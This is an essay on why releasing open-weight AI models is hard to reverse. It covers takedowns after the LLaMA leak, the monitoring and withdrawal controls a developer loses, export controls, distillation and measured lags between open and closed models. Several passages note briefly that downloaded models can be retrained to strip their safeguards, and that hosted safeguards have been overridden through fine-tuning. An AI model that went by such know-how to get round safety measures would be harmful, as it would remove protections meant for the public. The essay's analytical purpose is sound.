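# The irreversible spread of AI capabilities and the choices of later generations

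## What spreads, who inherits it, and what it means to foreclose a choice

An AI model of the kind that runs a chatbot is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The finished file holds what the model has learned, so anyone with the file and powerful enough computers can run the model without paying to train it again.

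Some developers keep a model's weights private and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, and they cannot recall all the copies afterwards. Whoever publishes a capable model therefore makes a decision for people who had no say in it, from next year's governments to people born long after the developer has gone out of business.

### Downloads and services

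A closed model runs on the company's computers, and users send it questions and receive only its answers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that the company can therefore change the safety filters, cut off a customer, watch for patterns of abuse or switch the model off. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can do none of this to their copies. Zhang takes from earlier work a list of five properties that set open-weight models apart, all of which result from releasing the weights. The public gains broader access, easier customisation, and the freedom to run and adapt the model on its own machines, while the developer loses the power to withdraw access and to monitor use.

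The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts models into seven levels of access, from systems that nobody outside the company can use, through apps and programming interfaces, to full publication of weights, data and code. One of the middle levels lets customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, while the weights stay with the company. The next level makes the weights themselves available, and this is the step that matters for permanence. The weights of Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are available, while those of OpenAI's GPT-5 are not. "Open source" properly means more than open weights. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

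A developer can also release a model in stages and keep the option of withholding its weights until the last one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Z.AI did this with its model GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access through a programming interface, and released the full weights only after the safety evaluations. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so this is a developer's account of its own conduct.

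People who download a model can adapt it to a minority language that no company serves, or run it without sending private data to anyone. They can also train away its safeguards, and Tse and colleagues note that a small number of harmful examples can be enough.

### A file, a method, an ability

Talk of AI "spreading" runs together several things that do not last in the same way.

A model file spreads by exact copying, and the model remains available as long as one copy survives and somebody has the hardware to run it. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so misuse at the frontier is mainly a worry about well-resourced actors. But one professional team can strip out the safeguards and post the altered version for everybody else. The number of copies is finite, so people could in principle delete them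 all, but nobody knows where they all are.

A method is a published way of doing something, such as a recipe for training models to reason step by step or for removing a model's refusals. Deleting the paper does not make its readers forget the method, and someone who never read it may work the method out alone. Methods also pass between closed and open developers. According to an update from the same series of reports, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), proprietary developers frequently adopt techniques from open-weight models, while improvements in closed systems often inform open research. A company that guards its weights may therefore still reveal much about how it made them. However, a written recipe can be useless to people who lack the tacit knowledge it requires, which is learned through practice and never fully written down, so some methods may be less durable than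 their publication suggests.

An ability is what people can do, by whatever route. An actor might be able to find exploitable flaws in software through an open-weight model, a paid service, a stolen file or a hired expert. Destroying one file doesn't remove the ability if there is a substitute, meaning another model or route that gives about the same capability. Evaluators therefore ask about marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what was already possible. Tse and colleagues count the added risk as minimal if an open model only reproduces what is cheap and accessible elsewhere.

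A model's abilities can also shrink without any change to its file. A model that breaks into today's software becomes less useful to an intruder once defenders have fixed the flaws it finds. Tse and colleagues account for this in their proposed thresholds for release, under which the same capability may be tolerable in a society with strong defences but not in one without them.

A developer can sometimes publish a model file while holding back an ability. If dangerous material is kept out of the training data, the model does not learn it, so later users have nothing to recover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which removing harmful examples from the data prevented malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone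 gives it later.

### Irreversible, and for whom

Whether a release is permanent thus depends partly on which of these one means, and also on what "permanent" means. Environmental law has already partly addressed the second question. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) notes that every loss is irreversible because time runs one way. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. Environmentalists mean something narrower, a large and lasting change for the worse, but Sunstein doubts that even this definition cleanly separates the reversible from the irreversible. People can restore a lost forest, so what matters is how much that costs and how long it takes.

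Climate scientists define irreversibility relative to a time scale. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's glossary, *AR6 SYR Annex I*, a disturbed state is irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the "time scale of interest". Published software has no useful equivalent of natural recovery, so for AI the definition has to refer to what people could do. An act is irreversible to the degree that later people could not undo it within a time and at a cost they could realistically accept.

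Whether a release can be reversed depends on more than the money needed to undo it. A world government willing to search every computer on Earth could perhaps erase a popular model, but hardly anyone would accept such a search. That is enough to make the release irreversible, even though deleting every copy is physically possible.

Whether a release is irreversible depends on how one describes it. Sunstein gives the example of a highway built in May. The government can tear it up later, but it can't change what happened on that land in May. Similarly, nobody can undo the fact that a company published a model on Tuesday, and nobody needs to. The description worth arguing about is that anyone who wants the model can get it, a situation people might one day end. Permanence is also not a harm in itself. Sunstein remarks that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but calls for no special precautions,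 and the same is true of releasing a mediocre translation model.

Recall means withdrawing something already released so that others can no longer use it. European law uses the word more loosely. In the AI Act Service Desk's edition of the European Union's AI Act, *Article 3* defines the recall of an AI system as "any measure aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, or taking it out of service, or disabling its use, so the measure does not have to succeed. *Article 93* in the same edition lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider of open weights could answer such a request in good faith by closing its download page and writing to every user it knows of. This would have some effect, since taking a model off the main hosting sites puts a significant barrier in the way of casual misusers, as the *International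 AI Safety Report 2026* notes. But it would not be a recall in the stricter sense if copies went on running elsewhere.

### Foreclosure

To foreclose is to remove a choice that successors would otherwise have had. Suppose a developer has published a model's weights and copies have spread. The people who come later can no longer decide

- that nobody has the model;
- who has it and who does not.

They can still decide

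- how to use it, and what to build on it;
- which uses to forbid, and whom to hold liable;
- how to defend against it, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA or preparing for cyberattacks.

Many choices remain open, but the lost ones matter because much of the regulation of dangerous things works by controlling who holds them. Tse and colleagues argue that releasing weights gives every kind of actor access at once, with no way to admit some and exclude others. Rules about use still apply after a release, but they are harder to enforce against people nobody can see. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta, whose licence explicitly prohibited military use but whose models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

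The definition depends heavily on the words "would otherwise have had." If another developer was going to publish an equivalent model within months, successors would have lost the choice anyway, and the release only brought the loss forward. It also matters who held the choice before the release. While a model stays closed, its owner decides who may use it, and the public shares in that decision only if a government can overrule the owner. Successors might therefore never really have had the choice, even without the release.

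Concern about the range of choices left to later generations is older than AI. The lawyer Edith Brown Weiss made "conservation of options" one of three duties between generations, in a framework that *Environmental Slow AI* (2026) applies to generative systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes the risk that people today will leave later generations too few options. It adds that the risk is smaller if later people have, and can afford, the means to adapt, a qualification that applies well to technology.

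### Successors, living and distant

Successors are the people who inherit the result of a release decision. The term is broader than "future generations" usually is. The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) reserves that phrase for generations "that do not yet exist", and a set of common principles for the United Nations system places children and youth among present generations. A ten-year-old in 2026 belongs to a present generation under that usage, but she is also a successor, because she may live with the consequences of this year's releases into the 2090s.

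"Generation" is ambiguous. Meijers (2018), in *Justice Between Generations*, distinguishes age groups, which people pass through as they grow older, from birth cohorts, to which they belong for life. Some cohorts overlap, while others never meet. This difference matters to philosophers because people who will live centuries from now cannot cooperate with anyone alive today or give anything back. The living have a great deal of power over these people, who have none over them, and even which individuals will exist depends on what the living do. Campos (2018), in *Intergenerational Justice Today*, therefore leaves justice between young and old to general theories of justice, and treats relations between generations that never meet as the problem that needs its own theory.

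Release decisions do not fit this division neatly. A ten-year-old will be able to vote in about eight years. She can then support a tax on the company that published a model, or a law that makes the company pay for damage. Power shifts between contemporaries in this way. But she can no longer choose who has the model, and in that respect she is like someone born in 2300. Young people alive today are as unable as distant generations to undo the release, but their case does not raise the harder questions about those generations, such as whether an act can wrong people who would not have existed without it.

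A large share of the people who inherit any particular model file may well be alive already, because models become outdated quickly. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that half of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones. That lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open one, is shorter than most parliamentary terms. The people who must first live with a release and build defences against it are therefore next year's officials and voters, along with children who will soon join them. Distant generations are more likely to inherit a method or an ability, and whatever institutions have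 grown up around it, than a file from the 2020s that anyone still wants to run.

The permanence of a release might give people now a special reason for caution, beyond the ordinary reason not to cause harm, because developers can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Keeping a choice open also has value of its own while better information is on the way. But withholding a model may be no less permanent. Sunstein observes that a five-year delay to an oil project in Alaska is an irreversible loss too, because people go without the oil they would have had in those years. Similarly, those who would have used a withheld model in the meantime have lost that use for good, and it is not obvious in advance whether their loss weighs less than a foreclosed choice.

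## What happens to model weights after release, and what can still be called back

In February 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook, tried to share the weights of LLaMA with researchers only. LLaMA was a family of four language models, the largest with 65 billion weights. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, a news item from that spring, it beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 test tasks. On 24 February Meta invited people at research institutions, government agencies and nongovernmental organisations to apply for access under a noncommercial licence. A week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan.

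The link used BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. CyberScoop reported at the time that several such links were soon circulating, and that someone had used Meta's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to ask the company to add one. Other users uploaded the model to GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta began sending takedown requests.

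US copyright law gives a hosting site a strong reason to comply with such requests, because a site that promptly removes material after a valid complaint generally escapes liability for its users' uploads. Meta sent GitHub its *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023) on 20 March, 17 days after the leak. Other users had already made many copies of the project on the site. Meta alleged that all or most of these copies infringed its rights as the original did, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories (project folders) without a court order. The notice did not affect the torrents or files already on people's own disks.

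Meta could complain because it had never licensed LLaMA to the public. A developer that publishes weights under a permissive licence has much weaker grounds for asking a site to take them down, because it has given everyone permission to copy them. It may also soon regret the release. In 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people downloaded the model before it was deleted and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face.

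A model is far easier to withdraw if it runs only on the developer's own computers. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). If Anthropic had already published the weights, the order would have shut down its service but not the copies people had downloaded.

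### Copies that are no longer the same file

Most people who download a model modify it, and many begin by compressing it. A weight usually takes up 16 bits, or two bytes, so LLaMA's 65 billion weights fill about 130 gigabytes, more than the memory of any single data-centre chip of that time. Rounding each weight to 8 bits halves the size, and rounding to 4 bits halves it again, with some loss of accuracy. Mondaq's *LLaMA Drama* reports that soon after the leak, users ran the 65-billion-weight model on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with at most 80 gigabytes of memory, and the 13-billion-weight model on a laptop. It also reports that Stanford researchers made a variant, Alpaca, that could run on a phone.

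After a model's weights are released, other people train it further for their own purposes, or merge it with another model by combining the two sets of weights, and then upload the result for others to alter. Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that public repositories now hold millions of models, and that a substantial share of them descend from relatively few originals. Each round of changes and uploads makes it harder to tell who made what and who should be held responsible for it.

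This makes takedowns less effective. A hosting site can automatically recognise an exact copy by comparing a short digital fingerprint of the file with a list. Compression or further training changes the fingerprint, so the site needs another way to trace an altered model to its original. Tse and colleagues describe methods that infer which original a variant came from, and watermarks that developers can hide in the weights themselves. Both can fail against someone who tries to evade them, though they make anonymous misuse harder. Tse and colleagues also cite research in which licence restrictions on an original model did not reliably carry over to the altered versions that people posted.

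A model trained on another model's outputs is harder still to trace. In distillation, someone asks one model a large number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. The second model contains none of the first one's weights, so a complaint about copying the weights does not obviously apply to it. Distillation works on closed models too. In 2026 some US officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation from American proprietary ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. But the owner of a closed model can notice a customer who asks a suspicious number of questions and close the account. Governments can help, and the Atlantic Council points to laws against credential fraud and, where they apply, against the theft of trade secrets. When someone runs an open model on their own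 machine, nobody else sees the questions.

### The controls a developer loses

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework, published by Concordia AI and Z.AI in November 2026, by going through an earlier one that assumed the developer kept control of its model. They marked each measure that fails once the weights are public. The main losses are these:

| Control | While the developer hosts the model | Once other people hold copies |
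|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can detect patterns of abuse | It cannot see use, or trace a harmful act back to a user |
| Rate limits | It can cap how much any one customer does | Only the user's own hardware sets a limit |
| Revoking access | It can close an account | There is no account to close |
| Pushing fixes | One update reaches every user | An update reaches only those who choose to install it |
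| Labelling output | It can mark text and images as machine-made | Users can run the model without the marking, or strip it out |
| Withdrawal | It can switch the model off | It can take down its own download page |

Developers cannot fix copies of a model that others have already downloaded, and this hurts people who mean no harm. When many applications rely on a few open models, a bias or security weakness in one model turns up in every application built on it. The developer may find the fault and publish a corrected version within a day, but a clinic that installed the old version two years ago must rely on itself or its software vendor to learn of the correction.

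Hosting does not give complete control either. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that customers have misused closed systems through their ordinary interfaces, and that some have overridden safeguards through the retraining services that companies sell. A company that provides a model to other businesses may also know little about how they use it. A developer of open weights can still learn about misuse by watching for abuse on similar hosted models and examining the variants that people post in public. Tse and colleagues still think hosting gives a developer more control than releasing the weights.

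People can also remove the safeguards from open weights, so a developer cannot count on its model's refusals to last.

### Why a released model can improve

People can do more with a model after its release, even if its weights stay the same. Suppose a developer publishes a model that only answers questions. A year later, somebody connects it to software that lets it search the web, run programs, check the results and try again. The model can now carry out long tasks that it would have failed on release day.

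New training methods have the same effect. Meta released its largest Llama 3 model in July 2024. The following February, researchers published about a thousand worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, and a little training on them was enough to make an ordinary open-weight model reason at length before answering. Anyone who had kept a copy of Llama could then try the same training on it. Nobody who tested Llama in July 2024 could have tried this, because the examples did not exist yet.

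Tests on release day therefore tend to understate what the released model can do. Ordinary tests, in which evaluators put questions to the model and grade the answers, give only a lower limit on its most dangerous capabilities. Tse and colleagues want developers to modify the model themselves before release, as a well-resourced misuser would, and judge it by the most dangerous version they can produce. This gives a better estimate of the upper limit, though one still based on the methods available at the time.

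Toh and Jain put the problem in terms of a model *A* and its descendants *A*₁ to *A*ₙ. The developer evaluates *A*, but people use the descendants, which no one has to evaluate first. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a model's training or tools change materially, which helps a developer that has not yet published the model. If the new tests show that a model already in circulation is too dangerous to release, the developer can warn people and help them prepare, but it can't undo the release.

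It is uncertain how much improvements made after release matter in practice. An old model with new tools may still be worse than a newer one that anybody can download, so the tools would add little to what a misuser could already do. Defenders, researchers and small companies also get these improvements, and may well make better use of them than criminals do. But the developer cannot know in advance how this will turn out, because it can test only the model it releases, not what others will later learn to do with it.

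### What export controls and bans can reach

Governments have tools that developers lack, but export law gives them little control over model weights that are already public. The US Export Administration Regulations do not apply to "published" software and technology, and the Biden administration kept that exemption when it extended the regulations to the weights of advanced models in January 2025. *The Parting Blow*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes one exception. The rule did cover a model built from open weights if the extra training took more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher.

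The same rule exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. Each open release trained with more operations would therefore have raised the threshold and exempted some closed models at other companies. This never happened, because the government never enforced the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

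A ban on downloading would be more direct, but Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, doubts that it would be lawful. Part of the difficulty is the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. Sharma observes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing. For example, an annual defence bill required the Chinese company DeepSeek's models to be removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days. Such restrictions have real force because a government is a large customer and can inspect its own computers, but they don't apply to private users.

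Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a ban could be implemented. It partly could, because a government can pressure hosting sites and cloud providers even if it never finds the people who already have the file. The Trump administration has reportedly considered an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea. It would rather have developers reduce the risks of open models to an acceptable level, as it thinks developers of closed models should.

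Export controls on open models would also fail to address much of what people worry about. According to Just Security, they would do little about misuse inside the United States, and they would end open access because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model.

Khawam concludes that developers lose control on publication, but that export controls can still work if they apply at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate because they are physical objects that few companies can make, and the largest models need a lot of them. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent out significant computing power to companies from certain countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies these as Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo,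 including China. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to stop these companies from training advanced models. It may delay the next model or make it weaker, but for a model that is already public, it can at most limit how many copies such a company runs at once and how much further training it can do.

Developers keep some control over commercial use. Sharma gives the example of Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Its licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. A cloud provider that ignored this clause would be easy to find and worth suing, unlike a hobbyist with a copy at home.

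### Rare, costly or unlawful

None of these measures deletes every copy. They make a model rarer, more expensive to use, or illegal, and each change affects different people.

Taking a model off the main sites mostly stops casual users. Making it unlawful stops hospitals, banks and most employers, which have a lot to lose and can be inspected, but does little to stop criminals who are already breaking more serious laws. Restricting chips affects even people who ignore the law, but only if their plans need a great deal of computing. Running thousands of copies day and night takes a data centre, while generating a few pages of text may take an afternoon on rented or second-hand equipment. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting access to one provider controls a capability or only who can use it easily. For published weights it is usually the latter, which can still help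 if a particular harm is common because access is easy.

A court is in a similar position. It can order a company to delete its copies and penalise it if it refuses, but it needs to know who to name in the order, and nobody has a list of the people who downloaded LLaMA.

The removal of Chinese equipment from American telephone networks gives some idea of the costs. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion for rural networks, then had to find another $3 billion as approved costs rose to $4.98 billion. Sharma reports that the work is still unfinished after six years. That equipment is in known places and belongs to known companies. Sharma concludes that nobody can rip out weights the way they can rip out radios. However, switching to a different model is often much easier than replacing a network. In Sharma's view, a ministry that can move its work to an American model within a few months is not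 yet dependent on a Chinese one. Successors could therefore end much of the ordinary, visible use of an open model, perhaps quite cheaply, if they had a replacement, but they could not make sure that nobody still had a copy.

These measures also affect the people who obey them first. A rule that takes a model away from every clinic but leaves it with a few hundred determined misusers may be worse than no rule, depending on how much harm those misusers can do and how many people would have joined them without the rule.

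### How a file wears out

Weights do not decay as machines do. Disks fail, but a copy on a new disk is as good as the original. However, everything outside the file that makes it useful can disappear.

To run, a model needs a program that arranges its weights in the right order and performs the right calculations. Programmers maintain this software for models that people use and lose interest in the rest, so an old weights file may stop working with current tools. But the program is tiny compared with the weights, and a competent programmer can rewrite it as long as a description of the model's design survives.

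Hardware requirements are also a weaker barrier than they look. According to Sharma, moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on the day of its release. Weights are therefore unlikely to be stranded on one kind of machine, even when a developer releases them in a data format designed for particular chips, as DeepSeek did in August 2025 for Chinese chips that were not yet on sale. Size is a stronger barrier for now. LLaMA was running on laptops within weeks of its release, but the largest models of 2026 are far too big for that, and most people can't run them at home. Compression and better hardware will probably weaken this barrier too, though nobody can say how fast.

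Models become obsolete mainly because better ones replace them. A model has no information about events after its training, and it loses its users when a newer one does the same work better or for less money. Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, in July 2023, less than five months after the leak, and most people then had little reason to want the leaked files. Sharma believes that suppliers therefore have some power over users, even though they can't take back released weights. A country that builds on a free model can keep it forever, but will fall behind without the next release, which the supplier may decide not to publish. The Chinese government is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of its companies' most advanced models.

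An obsolete model still works, though people have less reason to use it. Someone who wants the best available programming assistant will drop a three-year-old model, but a historian who wants to repeat an old experiment will keep it, and so will a fraudster if the letters it writes already fool people well enough.

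## How techniques and capabilities spread without any release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and build complete working attacks from them without human help. Anthropic did not publish the weights and gave access only to selected defenders of important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. By September Z.AI had published the weights of GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that this model could also build such attacks. Anyone could download a model with this ability about five months after Anthropic's announcement, and nobody has reported that Z.AI had the weights of Mythos Preview.

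### How others catch up

The easiest thing to pass on is the knowledge that something can be done. Researchers who don't know whether an approach will work must divide their effort among several, but once a rival succeeds they can concentrate on the one that worked. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other runners soon ran a mile in under four minutes once Roger Bannister had. One of its examples is AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, using limited public information. Another is OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. Within months of its release, several other companies had reasoning models, some of which took several times less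 computing to train. A company gives this knowledge away whenever it announces a product, and could keep it secret only by hiding the capability itself, which is difficult to do while selling it.

Researchers also change jobs and talk to friends at other companies. Someone who moves can bring tacit knowledge, such as which experiments failed. This helps leading companies as well as those that are behind. Epoch AI observes that researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, and that others move the opposite way.

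Capabilities sometimes spread without copying because companies develop them independently. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview and showed a similarly large jump in hacking ability. Training a leading model takes months, so it is more likely that the two companies developed this ability separately, by working on similar problems with similar methods, than that one imitated the other's announcement.

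Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, draws more on the original developer's work. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It is uncertain how much such data helps, but Epoch AI guesses that it lets a company approach the leaders' abilities with several times less computing, though not ten times less. When DeepSeek distilled its own R1 into smaller models, a version with 32 billion weights scored 73% on a mathematics competition test, against R1's 80%, while one with 1.5 billion weights scored 29%. Distillation also depends on access to the original model, so a developer can limit it by keeping its best model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

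A thief who copies the weights doesn't have to do the research or train the model. But a state or company that steals a model for an advantage has good reason not to share it, so a theft may add only one holder, whereas the LLaMA leak gave the model to anyone who wanted it. A theft can also go unnoticed, and the developer would then be counting on a lead over a rival that already had the model.

A company that knows how to build a model still needs the computers to train it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. It also points out that even a company that instantly understood a rival's methods would need perhaps three months for a new training run. This barrier falls over time as chips get cheaper and methods more efficient. *Open-weight models*, a page that collects Epoch AI's research on the subject, reports that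 models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models of the day within a year.

### Three measurements of the lag

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the hacking skills of open-weight and closed AI models. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks,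 and thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

In October 2026, Epoch AI compared models on a scale that combines several cybersecurity tests. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 scored 160, between two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best open model had therefore reached the level of the leading models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

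*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap between open and closed models using an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

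### Why the figures differ

The three calculations use different end dates. AISI counts from the release of the closed model to the release of the open one, while Epoch AI and Raschka count to the day of the comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag then grew to 93 days although neither model changed. GLM-5.3 had been public for some weeks when Epoch AI measured it, so AISI's method would have given a shorter lag. The move from "four to seven" in July to "six to seven" in October is therefore not evidence that open models fell back.

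The choice of tests matters at least as much. In July 2026, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) found in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the newly announced Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind the leading American models on Artificial Analysis's main index but about five months behind on Epoch AI's general index. According to scaling01, the first index gives a lot of weight to short programming jobs and agent tasks, which Kimi K3 was good at.

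Developers can also train models to do well on tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, puts open models four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. If that pattern is general, the shorter published lags partly result from the use of public tests. But two rather different methods give similar lags for general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of task they can complete and finds a lag of about 4.4 months, while Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index since January 2026.

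Closed models can also exist for some time before anyone outside the company can use them. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. A lag counted from the date a model becomes public correctly measures the time since customers could first use it, but understates the time since anyone first had it.

All these figures measure how long ago the leaders could first do what open models can do now. A developer that has just built something new needs to know how long others will take to match it. The two periods are equal only if both sides progress at the same steady pace. In July, scaling01 estimated that the best Chinese models, nearly all of which are open, would take about 11 months from April to match Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's general index, though the backward-looking lag was only about five months. That estimate may have been too long.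 By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken Claude Fable 5 on the different index that Raschka uses, and Claude Fable 5 scores nearly the same as Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index.

People can also easily mistake results on one skill for a test of a forecast about another. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind on the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and that a Chinese model rivalled the American leaders on key benchmarks ten weeks later. Moonshot's published results for that model, Kimi K3, included no cybersecurity tests, so they could not show whether Amodei was wrong.

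### One release and the date of the spread

Lags of a few months support the common argument for releasing a model that someone else would do it anyway. If an equivalent open model will appear in six months, a developer that publishes today only makes the capability irreversibly available six months sooner. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, from Risky Business' cybersecurity newsletter, applies this reasoning to Anthropic's decision to withhold its model.

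The argument works only if the substitute is open. A rival's closed model gives more people the capability, but the rival can still switch it off. Because GPT-5.5 was closed, it was not a reason to regard the spread of Mythos Preview's abilities as settled. GLM-5.3, which was open, gave much better grounds for that conclusion.

A simple model makes the argument more exact. Suppose open substitutes for a withheld model appear at random, at a constant average rate of *r* per year. The average wait for the first is 1/*r* years, and the probability that none has appeared after *t* years is exp(−*rt*). At two substitutes a year the average wait is six months. The chance that there is still none after two years is exp(−4), or about 2%. The result depends heavily on the rate:

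| Open substitutes per year | No substitute after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 14% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 90% | 82% |

A constant rate is not realistic, since it implies that rivals who have worked on a problem for a year are no closer to solving it than when they started. Real waits probably cluster more closely around the typical lag. Still, under this model, anyone who says "it will come out anyway" has to believe that substitutes appear often. If two appear each year, a developer has almost no hope of withholding a capability permanently, but if one appears every ten years, the developer's choice may determine whether others have the capability for the next decade.

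### Capabilities that nobody else pursues

The lags were measured on skills that many companies want to sell, such as programming, or on skills that develop alongside those, such as hacking. Few companies may want to train a model on specialised and dangerous biological data, so matching such a model might take much longer. AISI warns against generalising from its cyber results to other capabilities. A backward-looking lag can be measured only once an open model has caught up, so the average may leave out abilities that no open model has reached.

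Suppose that nine in ten withheld capabilities attract an average of two open substitutes a year, while nobody else ever pursues the tenth. The chance that a randomly chosen capability still has no substitute after two years is then about 12%, compared with 2% if every capability attracted substitutes at that rate. If a particular capability has gone two years without a substitute, there is an 86% chance that nobody else is pursuing it. As time passes without a substitute, its developer should become less confident that release is inevitable, even if the average lag for ordinary models stays at a few months. If nobody else is pursuing the capability, publishing it would be what makes its spread irreversible.

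### What a few months can change

A delay of months may have lasting effects even when a substitute is certain to come. AISI describes this delay as time for defenders to prepare. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparable open model arrived. This is Anthropic's account of its own decision, and finding a flaw doesn't mean it has been fixed everywhere. But a hospital that repaired its systems in June is safer in September, and patients whose records criminals steal in June can't regain their privacy when defences improve later.

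Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, thinks people exaggerated the danger. In October 2026 he argued that if Mythos had been released with open weights in April, attacks would have grown faster but there would not have been a new kind of disaster. His evidence was that little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. He revisited the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures later that month. He largely kept his view, though nervously, and conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for a costly and difficult period.

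His comparison is limited because GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent five months looking for flaws with a model of similar strength. A quiet September is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened in April. It fits Lambert's view that the danger was always modest, but also the view that the delay worked. The delay did not end the problem, though. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release.

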